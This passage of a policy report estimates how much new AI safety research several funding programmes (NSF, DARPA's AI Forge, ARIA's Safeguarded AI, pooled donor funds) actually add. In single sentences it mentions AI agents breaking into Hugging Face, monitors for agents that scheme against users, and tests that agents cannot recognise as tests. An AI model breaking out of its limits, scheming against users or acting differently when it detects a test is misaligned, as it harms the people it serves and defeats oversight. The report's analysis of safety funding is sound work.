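| Methods for autonomous systems in general | 5 | Pennsylvania; Pennsylvania with Berkeley; Illinois with South Carolina; Michigan with Arizona State and Ohio State; Nebraska-Lincoln with Augusta |
| Detecting data unlike the training data | 1 | Wisconsin-Madison |
| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard; UCLA with Illinois |

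All 11 projects count as technical safety research because they aim to make AI systems more reliable. But only Harvard's project and the one shared by UCLA and Illinois deal mainly with generative AI, the kind that frontier companies sell.

Several winners seem to have continued earlier work. The Illinois and South Carolina team is extending "Simplex", an older design in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a more complex one misbehaves. The Virginia team is stress-testing existing software for self-driving cars. One Pennsylvania team came from the university's robotics laboratory, the GRASP Lab. Such researchers could have applied to other NSF programmes. According to the Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for government contractors, NSF was also running a "robust intelligence" programme on the limits of core AI algorithms.

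Some of the work continues. GrantEngine, a website that copies grant records, lists an award of up to $400,000 to researchers who are testing their methods on small self-driving cars. The listed end date, July 2027, fits either a four-year project from the first round or a three-year project from the second.

The programme has ended. Its final deadline was in January 2024, and NSF has archived the call. Open Philanthropy later offered about $40m directly to safety researchers, perhaps because it preferred to choose projects itself or because it had hired enough staff to do so.

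### Why a donor might pay through an agency

Open Philanthropy also made direct grants to academics at Stanford, MIT and Berkeley, so it didn't need NSF to reach well-known professors. NSF was more useful for finding researchers Open Philanthropy's staff didn't know, such as those at Nebraska-Lincoln and Augusta.

NSF also assessed the proposals. It usually sends each one to three to ten outside experts and tries to decide within six months. This help is valuable to a donor with more money than staff. But Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could only observe the review, and NSF made the decisions. Reviewers from control engineering will tend to favour good control engineering, whether or not it helps with the risks that worry the donor.

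A donor that mainly wants research on advanced AI can get quite different projects from another intermediary. *Funding groundbreaking research in AI safety* lists FAR.AI's grants, including one to Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley, who is trying to explain the decisions of systems that already play chess and Go better than people. Berkeley's two NSF projects, by contrast, concern power grids and the control of systems in unknown environments.

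The best financial argument for using NSF is that it added $15m to the donor's $5m. If none of that $15m would otherwise have gone to safety, the donor's $5m led to $20m of research, and the arrangement beat direct grants as long as a dollar granted by NSF was worth more than 25 cents granted by the donor directly. If half of the $15m was new to safety, the threshold rises to 40 cents. If none was new, NSF's grants had to be as good as the donor's own.

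Suppose the donor valued only the two generative AI projects and Wisconsin's work on unfamiliar data, and valued them as highly as projects it would have chosen itself. If all the projects cost the same, these three account for 27% of the money. Paying through NSF would then have been worthwhile only if at least 89% of the $15m was new money for safety. This estimate leaves out the staff time the donor saved and any prestige that NSF's support gave the field.

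### How AI Forge works

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a programme on interpretability, control and robustness against attack. DARPA and NSF developed it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In January 2026 they held a workshop with eight frontier companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The workshop produced a list of 15 research challenges, five on each subject, which the organisers plan to revise every six months.

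GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the website that handles applications, explains the selection process:

1. Each university submits one five-page proposal on one challenge.
2. A Governing Council invites some of the teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day".
3. The council chooses the winners, and Riverside Research, the non-profit administrator, negotiates their contracts.
4. The winners work for 12 months and then demonstrate their results to the council.

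Only American universities and military academies can lead projects. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, though other foreign researchers may take part with approval. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, 11 of them military or intelligence bodies.

The published award sizes differ because they come from different stages. In June 2026 DARPA expected projects to cost between $750,000 and $3m or more, according to EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*. GovSignals later gave a cap of $1.5m for the initial round, including pay and overheads but not computing. Manifund gives about the same figure for the second call. It may have counted June's request for information as the first call, or the cap may have stayed the same from one round to the next. Either way, $1.5m is the better guide, though the award for a project that needs a lot of computing could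 be much larger.

The whole programme is worth $40m, according to a Department of War statement reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. That would pay for at most 26 projects at the cap, and fewer after administration and computing costs. Nearly 130 universities responded to the June request. Granted AI, another grants website, lists 24 August as the deadline for proposals. DARPA had listed no awards on its programme page by late October.

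### Would companies have paid for it?

DARPA's *AI Forge*, the report that sets out the challenges, argues that private industry neglects these problems because they lack an "immediate commercial payoff". The organisers therefore expect p, the share of public money going to projects with another payer, to be low. They also hope that early results will crowd in company money by persuading frontier companies to invest.

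Yet DARPA also promotes the programme to companies as a way to use university talent on "pre-competitive" problems, whose solutions every company could share. Companies evidently want the results, but they might not have paid for them, because each company would bear the full cost of work that also helped its rivals. A company at the workshop could have proposed a problem it would never fund alone, or one it already planned to study but preferred taxpayers to fund, and the final list doesn't show which.

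The answer probably varies between challenges. The last column below is a judgement based on companies' incentives and past research.

| Challenge | Who else might pay | Chance of another payer |
|---|---|---|
| Models that recognise their own uncertainty and ask for help | Frontier companies, because this makes a better product | High |
| Secure "sandboxes" that limit what an AI agent can do | Frontier companies | High |
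| Working out which internal mechanisms cause a decision | Anthropic and safety donors | Medium to high |
| Tests that predict how agents behave in real use | Companies, donors and the UK government | Medium |
| Protecting groups of agents when an attacker controls some of them | Companies, mainly for their own agents | Medium |
| Common standards for measuring robustness | Few, since companies benefit from easy tests | Low |

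The chance that such work would happen without public funding can change quickly. DARPA published the challenges on 1 June 2026, and the following month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI now has an urgent reason to pay for better sandboxes, which it may not have had in January.

Other governments might also fund this work. AI Forge's goals include tests that agents can't recognise as tests, and ways to estimate the risk of rare but catastrophic failures. The UK's Alignment Project already funds the ELLIS Institute to work on the first and Bei Jiang to work on the second. A second team working on the same problem can still be useful, especially if it uses different methods, but it adds less than the first.

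AI Forge may make research more widely available even where a company would have done it anyway. Teams are expected to release their results under permissive open-source licences, which let anyone use and adapt them.

### What the military purpose changes

Much of what the armed forces need is also useful outside the military. A commander and a hospital manager both want to know why an AI agent took a particular action and how to stop it. Other parts of the programme, such as preventing an agent from moving data between classification levels, matter less to general safety research.

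Some of the work could also make AI more capable. One challenge is to protect systems that keep learning after release. The organisers have decided that the military benefits of such systems outweigh the risks, but a safety researcher might prefer that nobody used them, because a system that keeps changing may no longer behave as it did in tests. Another challenge concerns AI that plans and carries out scientific research. NSF assistant director Erwin Gianchandani said in the agency's announcement that AI Forge would "propel advancements in AI capabilities".

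DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), hypothesizes that this research will speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. Faster adoption could mean that systems have become more reliable, or that agencies are using them before anyone has solved the harder problems.

### Estimates for both programmes

The two programmes differ in who chose the topics, how long the grants last and who picks the winners.

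| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $15m public, $5m from donors | $40m public |
| Who shaped the topics | NSF and its donor partners | Three government bodies, after a workshop with companies and agencies |
| Who picks the winners | NSF, after outside peer review | Governing Council, after presentations |
| Size and length of grants | About $1m over three or four years | Up to $1.5m over one year, plus computing |

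AI Forge can spend about five times as much per project each year. A professor can't easily recruit doctoral students for a one-year project, so the programme will favour teams that already have staff. Some of those people may leave other safety work, which would raise d, the share of new research lost to displacement. But non-profits such as Redwood Research can't lead projects, so the programme is less likely to take up their researchers' time. The limit of one proposal per university also spreads the money beyond the few campuses that safety donors know best.

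The estimates below use the additionality formula, with the plausible range in brackets. They assume that NSF spent the full $20m it planned and that a fifth of AI Forge's $40m goes to administration, narrowly military work or research that mainly makes AI more capable. They exclude any computing or model access that companies donate.

| Term | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
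| G, public money for safety research | $15m | $32m ($24m to $36m) |
| M, partners' money | $5m | none |
| p, public money for projects with another payer | 0.40 (0.20 to 0.70) | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.60) |
| r, freed money that stays in safety | 0.20 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.35 (0.10 to 0.60) |
| q, partners' money that would have gone to safety anyway | 0.90 (0.70 to 1.00) | not applicable |
| d, research lost to displacement | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.20) | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.30) |
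| **Net new research** | **$9.6m ($4.4m to $14.0m)** | **$21.0m ($7.7m to $32.1m)** |

For Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, r is low because the most likely alternative was another NSF programme, which would have spent the freed money on other computer science. Private alternatives were scarcer in 2023 than they are now. Schmidt Sciences, for example, launched its safety programme only later (Adams 2025, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences*). The value of q is high because Open Philanthropy would probably have given its $5m to other safety work.

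For AI Forge, r is an average of the high value for safety donors and the low value for companies.

The central estimates are 64 cents of new research per public dollar for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and 53 cents for AI Forge. The Alignment Project's central estimate was slightly more than £1 of new research for each £1 from its lead department. Its estimate was higher partly because safety donors were more often the ones who would otherwise have paid, and partly because its partners brought some new money. None of these figures measures how useful the research is.

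### How to find out more

NSF gave its donor partners access to the proposals and reviews, so Coefficient Giving may be able to identify the teams that NSF rejected. It could then check how many did the work anyway and who paid for it. Some of these teams will have won money in the second round, and an evaluator would need to count them separately. NSF also requires winners to acknowledge its support and the donors' in their publications. Researchers usually list their other funders in the same place, so an evaluator could use these papers to see how often the teams had several sources of money.

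The first three-year grants should have ended around late 2026, so evaluators can now start to check whether the recipients stay in safety research without the programme. If most of them do, they may have found new funders, or they may already have been doing this work before the grants. Checking their publications from before 2023 would help distinguish these explanations.

AI Forge could produce better evidence because it is only beginning. Teams that lose at Pitch Day would make a good comparison group, since the council will have judged their ideas promising. Universities that hold internal contests for their single place will also have lists of teams that never got to apply. But rejected teams can try again about every six months, so a team that loses one round may win the next before the first winners have finished. The evaluator should therefore contact the losing teams soon after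 each decision and ask whether they have started work, looked for other funding or decided to wait.

DARPA could estimate what companies would have paid for by asking the eight that attended the workshop how much they spend on each challenge. If it asked again at each six-monthly revision, it could see which problems companies had taken up and move its own money to the rest. Companies might not want to reveal their budgets, but even a confidential answer of "nothing", "a little" or "a lot" would be more informative than their help in choosing the topics.

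## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI is a £59m attempt to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safe behaviour. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that backs high-risk research, has run it since 2024. Probably no other funder would have paid for the whole agenda, though several were already paying for parts of it. But other funders may have declined to back the whole agenda because they expected it to fail, so the research could be worth little even if almost none of it would have happened without ARIA. ARIA has also changed the programme substantially, cancelling an £18m machine learning grant in 2025 and shifting its demonstrations towards cybersecurity in 2026.

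### How a mathematical guarantee works

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a paper by the programme's first director, David Dalrymple, and colleagues, describes three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI system meets the specification.

Suppose an AI controller decides every second how much power the batteries on a small electricity grid should store or release. The world model consists of equations for how the grid responds, with ranges for uncertain conditions such as demand, wind and equipment failures. The specification requires the chance of a blackout this year to be at most 1 in 10,000. The proof has to hold for every combination of conditions within those ranges.

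One kind of proof gives every state of the grid a risk score, which is never negative. The score is at least 1 in a blackout and 0.0001 at the start of the year. The verifier confirms that, under this controller, the score never rises on average from one second to the next, so the average stays at or below 0.0001. Since a blackout scores at least 1, the chance of one is at most 1 in 10,000.

Finding a suitable score is hard, so the programme leaves that to AI. Checking the score is much easier. A small program that people have verified can do it, so nobody has to trust the AI that found the score.

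In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original plan, Dalrymple (2024) argues that tests can reveal dangers, but finding none gives little assurance because testers can't try everything. A proof covers every situation included in a mathematical model, but none outside it. If engineers modelling a power grid forgot that a cyberattack could disconnect half the batteries, the guarantee does not hold during such an attack. Dalrymple proposes having people audit the model and running software that raises an alarm when data from the real grid stop fitting it.

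He also describes a fallback for controllers that are too complex to verify in advance. Before each action, software checks whether a simple backup controller could still return the grid to a safe state. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over.

### The planned budget and the actual spending

ARIA promised £59m over four years, starting with £3.5m for theory (*Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards*, 2024). It planned two phases of applications (ARIA, 2024) and offered a single large grant for machine learning (ARIA, 2025). Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) gives the figure for software.

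| Part | Planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Theory: mathematical languages for models, specifications and proofs | £3.5m | 22 projects, of which seven had closed by November 2025 |
| Software and interfaces for using those languages | £14.2m | Continues, with a larger budget |
| Machine learning: AI that builds models and finds proofs | £18m | Cancelled in 2025 |
| Applications, first phase | £5.4m | Nine teams, which can finish their projects |
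| Applications, second phase | £8.4m | Dropped in 2026 in favour of cybersecurity |

These parts add up to £49.5m. The rest presumably covers smaller items, such as research on how society should govern the technology.

The theory projects listed on ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI* would average about £160,000 each if they shared the £3.5m, but the actual grants vary widely. Three Oxford professors received £682,000, £234,000 and £85,000 (University of Oxford, *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI*). Oxford also leads two of the nine applications projects (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

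ARIA has spent much less than it promised. ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) records £2.3m in 2024–25 and £14.6m in 2025–26 for "Mathematics for Safe AI", the research area that contained the programme. The total of £16.9m is 29% of the promised £59m, and it may include other work, because ARIA also offered separate seed grants of up to £500,000 in this area (ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*). To spend the rest by the end of 2027, when the programme closes, ARIA would have to pay out about £2m a month, up from £1.2m a month in 2025–26. ARIA may not try to spend it all, because it deliberately leaves money unspent when projects disappoint.

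### What changed in 2025 and 2026

ARIA stopped the competition for the £18m machine learning grant close to the deadline of 1 October 2025. It had already funded a handful of teams to write full proposals. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought that many of the abilities he had wanted the grant to develop would arrive soon "by default". He would probably have rejected every applicant anyway.

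This was in effect a judgement about additionality. If companies would have produced 80% of the results themselves, and would have spent none of the money they saved on safety, the £18m grant would have added only £3.6m of research. ARIA moved the money to the theory and software, where it adds £12.6m if 70% of the spending is additional.

But the companies' progress doesn't replace everything the grant would have bought. ARIA wanted a non-profit with strong security to do the work, under a board that would decide what was safe to publish, because Dalrymple thought the methods could also help people misuse AI.

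Early in 2026 ARIA dropped the second phase of applications as well. The original aim was to demonstrate a safer way of releasing powerful AI, in which a developer would release only systems with guarantees for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid, rather than a general chatbot. This assumed that the most dangerous models might not become openly available. ARIA now says that rapid progress has proved this assumption wrong.

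Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him as director. Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), adds a political reason for the changes. Dalrymple had hoped that governments and companies would agree to use the most advanced AI only inside systems with guarantees. Ammann considers a timely agreement less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI.

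In practice this means using AI to write secure software and prove that it works as intended. Dalrymple's leading idea in the interview was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Such a firewall is useful whether the attacker is a person or an AI, so this part of the programme is closer to cyber defence than to technical AI safety research. But checking code that AI agents have written counts as safety research, because it makes the agents' work more reliable.

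A call for cybersecurity projects closed on 1 July 2026, but by early December ARIA hadn't announced the winners. It had since opened another call with no fixed closing date. Teams will build software in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will try to break it.

### Who else was paying for formal guarantees

Dalrymple wrote in 2024 that very little research effort was going into quantitative guarantees, even compared with AI safety as a whole. He had an interest in saying so, but Delaney and colleagues' count of company papers supports his claim, since only two of the 80 were on safety by design. However, other funders had paid for related work.

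| Payer | What it supported | How it differs from ARIA's agenda |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA | HACMS, a programme that built verified software for vehicles, including a helicopter | The proofs concerned conventional software |
| NSF and Coefficient Giving | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, including a design with a trusted backup controller | Separate university projects, with no shared software |
| Google DeepMind and DeepSeek | AI that proves mathematical theorems | Finds proofs, but doesn't model the physical world |
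| LawZero's early backers | Scientist AI | A different route to safer AI |

Ammann cites the work by DARPA and the two companies as a foundation for the programme. Kathleen Fisher, who created HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. Attackers hired to test the HACMS software failed to defeat its verified components, but verifying larger programs has always taken far more effort. ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of that work.

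Other funders were therefore probably more likely to pay for these pieces individually than for the attempt to combine them into one set of tools. Someone else might still be interested in the tools, however. Dalrymple says frontier companies are eager for new tasks on which to train their models, and that software proofs would suit them because a model can't easily cheat a proof checker. A company that wanted such tasks badly enough would pay for them but might not share them, whereas ARIA requires open publication of the tools by default.

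Many of the researchers were already working on related mathematics before the programme began, and the leaders of at least six of the 22 theory projects had published relevant papers. For instance, Alessandro Abate of Oxford and Mirco Giacobbe of Birmingham, who now lead separate ARIA projects, co-wrote a 2021 paper on training neural networks to find proofs of stability. Abate's project builds on what Oxford calls an "established area", and a research council might well have funded it.

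Others had fewer alternatives. ARIA lists David Corfield and Matteo Capucci as independent researchers, so they may have had no university salary. In April 2026 Capucci published a paper with David Jaz Myers, the leader of another ARIA project, on combining proofs about parts of a system into a proof about the whole. They might have written it without ARIA's funding, but ARIA held regular workshops to bring its teams together, which a research council funding the two separately would have been less likely to do.

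ARIA hasn't announced that a private funder has taken over any of the projects. By November 2025 it had marked seven theory projects as closed without naming a later funder, though they may simply have finished. HASH, a start-up, is the most likely to attract private money. It interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and is now building tools with industrial partners.

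The cancelled £18m grant offers a better test of whether the work would happen without public funding. Several teams were preparing detailed proposals when the grant was cancelled, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of any one proposal. An evaluator could ask each team whether it went ahead with the work and, if so, who paid. The evaluator could ask the same of the nine applications teams, which lost their chance of second-phase funding a few months later.

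### An estimate

The calculation below covers the £16.9m that ARIA had spent by March 2026. It counts all of that as safety research, which is a generous assumption for the more abstract mathematics. ARIA was willing to pay projects' full costs and has disclosed no contributions from partners, so M is zero. The other values are judgements.

| Term | Central value | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
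| p, public money for projects with another payer | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.60 | Few wanted the whole agenda, but many teams had related work under way |
| r, freed money that stays in safety | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.40 | Research councils would mostly spend it on other mathematics and computing |
| d, research lost to displacement | 0.05 | 0 to 0.15 | Most of the researchers came from outside AI safety |
| **Net new research** | **£12.2m** | **£6.6m to £15.9m** | |

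The central estimate is 72p of new research for each public pound. The Alignment Project's figure was 76p before counting its partners' money, even though its projects were more likely to have another funder. Safeguarded AI's figure is lower because r is lower here, as the most likely alternative funders were research councils rather than safety donors. With the Alignment Project's r of 0.7, the estimate for Safeguarded AI would be 86p.

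### Is it good that nobody else would pay?

ARIA's programmes are supposed to pursue things "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". This is close to requiring high additionality, but an agency can meet that requirement by funding bad ideas. Donors and companies may refuse a project because nobody can profit from it, or because they think it won't work. Either reason makes p low, but only projects refused for the first reason are clearly good value for the public.

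Dalrymple acknowledges that people commonly consider guarantees for advanced AI "impossible or impracticable", and he designed each part of the programme to challenge one of their objections. The theory and software are meant to show that safety in the real world can be defined precisely enough. The machine learning is meant to show that a system with a guarantee can compete with one without, and the applications are meant to show that organisations would use it.

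ARIA justifies public funding by arguing that someone has to find out whether the sceptics are right, and that private funders have little reason to. It is meant to tolerate failure under its founding law, and Fisher writes that "a well-understood failure is often the most direct path to progress". This argument is reasonable as long as the programme actually tests the objections. But ARIA cancelled the machine learning grant and the second phase of applications before either could produce a result. The cancellations may have been right, but they leave the objections about cost and adoption largely untested outside cybersecurity, so even a failure would teach less than Dalrymple intended.

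Additionality alone doesn't determine a grant's expected benefit, which is the share of the work that wouldn't happen without the grant, multiplied by the chance of success and by the benefit of succeeding. Two hypothetical £10m grants could therefore be equally additional but differ in expected benefit.

| | Long shot | Ordinary project |
|---|---|---|
| Additional share | 95% | 40% |
| Chance of success | 2% | 20% |
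| Benefit if it succeeds | £200m | £200m |
| **Expected benefit of the grant** | **£3.8m** | **£16m** |

The long shot has more than twice the additionality but still loses money in expectation. If its success were worth £2bn, the expected benefit would be £38m and it would be the better choice. The case for a programme like ARIA's therefore depends on how much success would be worth.

Some of the possible gains are commercial. ARIA put the cost of balancing Britain's electricity grid in 2022/23 at £7bn, so a 1% saving would be worth £70m a year, more than the whole programme costs. A grid operator could itself pay for the technology once it was nearly ready.

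The largest gain would have been the international agreement to rely on guarantees. In Dalrymple's simplified model, countries and companies would have reason to agree if the work took less than 15 years and produced more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way. Ammann now thinks a timely agreement is less likely, which makes the programme less valuable by its original standard. That doesn't make the work any more likely to happen without the programme, because nobody else has become more willing to fund it.

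The cybersecurity projects should be easier to judge. ARIA could publish how large a program each team verified, how much that cost compared with earlier efforts such as HACMS, and whether the attackers got in.

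## Pooled funds that governments do not lead

Companies and private donors also pool money for AI safety without a government in charge. Most of it would probably have gone to safety work anyway, so these pools have more effect on which projects get funded than on how much money the field has. New money probably made up a larger share of the companies' AI Safety Fund than of the donors' pools, but the fund was small and has nearly ended. The donors' pools are growing quickly, partly because Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, now gives through them too.

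### The AI Safety Fund

The four founding members of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 to support independent research on advanced models. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund had over $10m. Some of this came from Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, but the Forum doesn't say how much each contributor gave.

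The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund independently at first. It announced the first round of grants in April 2024, and its next call for proposals closed in January 2025. In June 2025 Meridian said it was shutting down, and the Forum took over. The Forum chose 11 new grantees from over 100 proposals and named them that December, almost eleven months after the deadline, in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025). They received just over $5m in total, an average of about $455,000 each.

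About half of the 11 projects concern biological threats or hacking. The University of Illinois is assessing the hacking risks of AI agents that can operate a computer, and Apollo Research is building monitors to catch agents that scheme against their users. A project at the California Institute of Technology uses AI to detect biological threats, so it is closer to biosecurity than to technical AI safety.

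The best reason to think the companies' money was new is that they could share the cost. Suppose a test for dangerous biological knowledge costs $1m and is worth $400,000 to each of four companies. None would pay for it alone, but it is worth $1.6m to the four together. The fund supported a test of this kind, the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio developed to find out whether AI models could help someone do dangerous work with viruses (Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*).

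But frontier companies already had strong reasons to test for dangerous abilities, and some of the grantees had other funders. SecureBio received $754,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025. FAR.AI, another of the 11, received money that year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving. Two of the pooled fund's philanthropic contributors, Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, would presumably have given their share to other safety work.

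Suppose the companies provided $7m of the $10m and half of that was new to safety research, while only a tenth of the donors' $3m was new. The fund would then have added $3.8m before accounting for displacement. This result depends mostly on the share of the companies' money that was new, and the figure of half is a guess.

### What happened when the fund ran down

The fund's $10m is about what Coefficient Giving committed every ten days in 2025. Even if the four companies had split the full amount equally, each would have paid only $2.5m. The Forum now plans to spend what remains on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". Its page no longer has an invitation for researchers to register for future rounds. Manifund found no new grantees in 2026.

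This doesn't prove that the companies now give less to outside researchers. OpenAI's £5.6m for the British government's Alignment Project is worth about $7.5m, three times an equal share of the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic and Microsoft also joined the project. The companies may have moved their support to a pool with better publicity and more staff to judge proposals. In that case, the government crowded out the companies' own pool, and some of the money the Alignment Project attracted wasn't new.

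The change still matters to research teams, because a group that the AI Safety Fund paid to test hacking skills may not qualify for a programme on alignment theory. The group also can't count on a renewal, because the companies never promised regular contributions.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund allocates money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes donors' money through a selection method called the S-Process, short for "simulation process". It is meant to let several evaluators with different views each direct some of the money. A company called Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) runs the process.

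Applicants first request a "speculation grant" from a group of about 40 people, who each have $400,000 to $500,000 to give away quickly. Winning one guarantees that the application can enter the main round.

For each applicant they assess, evaluators then draw a curve showing how valuable the next dollar would be at every level of funding, which economists call a marginal utility function. The first $100,000 might be very valuable because it lets a team hire a researcher, while the tenth $100,000 might sit in the bank. Donors draw similar curves for the evaluators. For example, a donor might trust one evaluator with the first $2m and divide anything beyond that between two. Software calculates grants from these curves. The evaluators discuss and revise their curves during the round, and the donor can adjust the final amounts (Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations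 Announcement* (2025)).

*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) is the launch post for a newer platform based on the same process. On this platform, two donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If one wants to give more than the other, that donor pays the rest alone.

Suppose Ann has $200,000 to give and Ben has $100,000, and two teams have applied. The scores show how much each donor values a dollar given to each team.

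| | Ann's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability team | 10 up to $150,000, then 2 | 8 up to $90,000, then 3 |
| Robustness team | 5 up to $200,000 | 6 up to $200,000 |

Both donors want to start with the interpretability team. Ann has twice Ben's budget, so she pays two thirds of anything they fund together.

| Step | Interpretability team has | Robustness team has | Ann has left | Ben has left |
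|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann pays $60,000 and Ben $30,000 for interpretability | $90,000 | $0 | $140,000 | $70,000 |
| Ann alone pays another $60,000 for interpretability | $150,000 | $0 | $80,000 | $70,000 |
| Ann pays $80,000 and Ben $40,000 for robustness | $150,000 | $120,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Ben alone pays another $30,000 for robustness | $150,000 | $150,000 | $0 | $0 |

If Ann and Ben had given without knowing each other's plans, the interpretability team would have received $240,000 and the robustness team $60,000. The process raises no extra money, but it moves $90,000 to work that both donors value more.

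The same method can show what a donor adds. Without Ben, Ann would have given $150,000 to interpretability and $50,000 to robustness. Ben's donation gave the robustness team $100,000 more and left the interpretability team's total unchanged. The $30,000 he paid towards the interpretability grant was deadweight, but it freed the same amount of Ann's money for robustness. In the additionality formula, r is 1 here because all the freed money stays in the field. r would be lower if Ann cut her budget after seeing Ben's.

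Habryka's platform lets donors run this kind of simulation before they commit any money. A public agency that joined a round could estimate p, the share of its money going to projects that others would fund, by comparing the grants with and without its budget. The estimate would miss donors outside the round, the largest of which is Coefficient.

The fund also averages all the real evaluators' curves to create an artificial evaluator, which can help applicants that many evaluators like but few rank first. FAR.AI received $676,000 of its $919,000 in 2025 through the artificial evaluator, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute received nearly all of its $1.6m through the evaluators on one track.

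### The 2026 round

The fund recommended $63.1m across 115 grants in its main 2026 round, according to Manifund, up from an earlier estimate of $14m to $28m. Tallinn provided $34.1m and Moskovitz $29.0m. The fund had originally announced Tallinn as the only donor.

Tallinn had provided all of the $34.3m that the fund recommended in 2025, so his contribution stayed almost the same and Moskovitz accounts for the whole increase. Moskovitz would probably have given most of his $29m to AI safety through Coefficient otherwise, so the round's growth added little new money to the field. But it did change who allocated that money. Three evaluators on the "Freedom Track", which is meant to focus on preventing AI from concentrating power, directed $31.2m, almost half the total. The fund had expected that track to distribute $2m to $4m.

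Only some of this money pays for technical research. In 2025, the five largest recipients were a forecasting group, an AI policy group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a biosecurity project and the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong.

An evaluator in the 2026 round criticised the process in a post called *SFF is very suboptimal*. Applicants waited five months for a decision, and evaluators were supposed to consider around 200 applications in 30 hours. This evaluator didn't read any application in full. The software had many bugs, and some evaluators misunderstood the curves they were drawing. Another evaluator drew curves implying that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7m, and changed them after the first objected.

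The author also thought that evaluators paid too little attention to what Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, would do. Good Ventures is often happy for other donors to stop supporting organisations it fully funds and support good projects it won't fund. If Tallinn gives to an organisation that Good Ventures fully funds, he mostly saves Good Ventures money.

SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 applications and that over $8m in speculation grants had already gone out in April and May. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated grants in four of the fund's rounds, agreed with the specific criticisms in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) but thought well of the process overall.

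The organisers admitted a more serious problem in September. SFC had asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants, and had told evaluators that this panel could approve or veto them, although its opinions weren't binding. Ashkie took responsibility for the mistake in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). He also acknowledged that the process had caused delays and that SFC had refused to handle some grants that evaluators recommended.

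Three of the panel's four publicly named members, FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and the Foundation for American Innovation, had received money from the 2025 round. They know the field well, but they may compete with the applicants they judged. SFC tells evaluators how many members were for or against a grant, but keeps each member's opinion confidential.

*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) may be the fund's most useful publication for a government looking for work that nobody else will fund. It lists projects that evaluators would have given more money if Tallinn had provided it. These projects have passed an expert assessment but could still use more money. A government would need to ask whether Coefficient had since funded them.

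### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 as a platform where any large donor can use the S-Process. It is meant to fix several of the older fund's problems. Applicants answer four required questions, evaluators can stick to subjects they know, and nobody can veto another donor's grant. Donors can also give trusted people a budget to make immediate grants to urgent projects. If one of them gives a project $10,000 and the project also receives a grant in the next round, the first $10,000 of the new grant refills that person's budget.

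The platform normally adds 5% to each grant and pays 2% to the evaluators who recommended it. On $45m of grants, evaluators would earn a total of up to $900,000. The pay could attract better evaluators than unpaid work would, but it also gives them a reason to recommend what rich donors already like, because their income depends on how much money donors entrust to them.

Habryka's launch post gave this tentative list of funders for the first round:

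| Funder | Planned amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10m, if others gave $10m |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5m |
| Two anonymous donors | over $5m |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2m |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | about $2m |
| Two smaller donors | about $0.3m |

By mid-November 2026 Lightcone Commons had decided the first round's grants and published a report on them. It had expected to distribute about $45m, nearly twice the $24.3m on the July list. The total includes more than technical safety research, since one grant of $275,000 went to Manifold Markets, a prediction market company.

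### When a conditional pledge brings in new money

Tallinn's condition appears to mean that his $10m brought in another $10m. That second $10m is new to AI safety only if the other donors joined because of his pledge and would otherwise have spent the money on something else or kept it.

The invented figures below compare two pools in which other donors give $10m to meet the condition.

| $m | Mostly existing safety donors | Mostly newcomers |
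|---|---|---|
| Other donors' money | 10 | 10 |
| Would have joined without the pledge | 6 | 2 |
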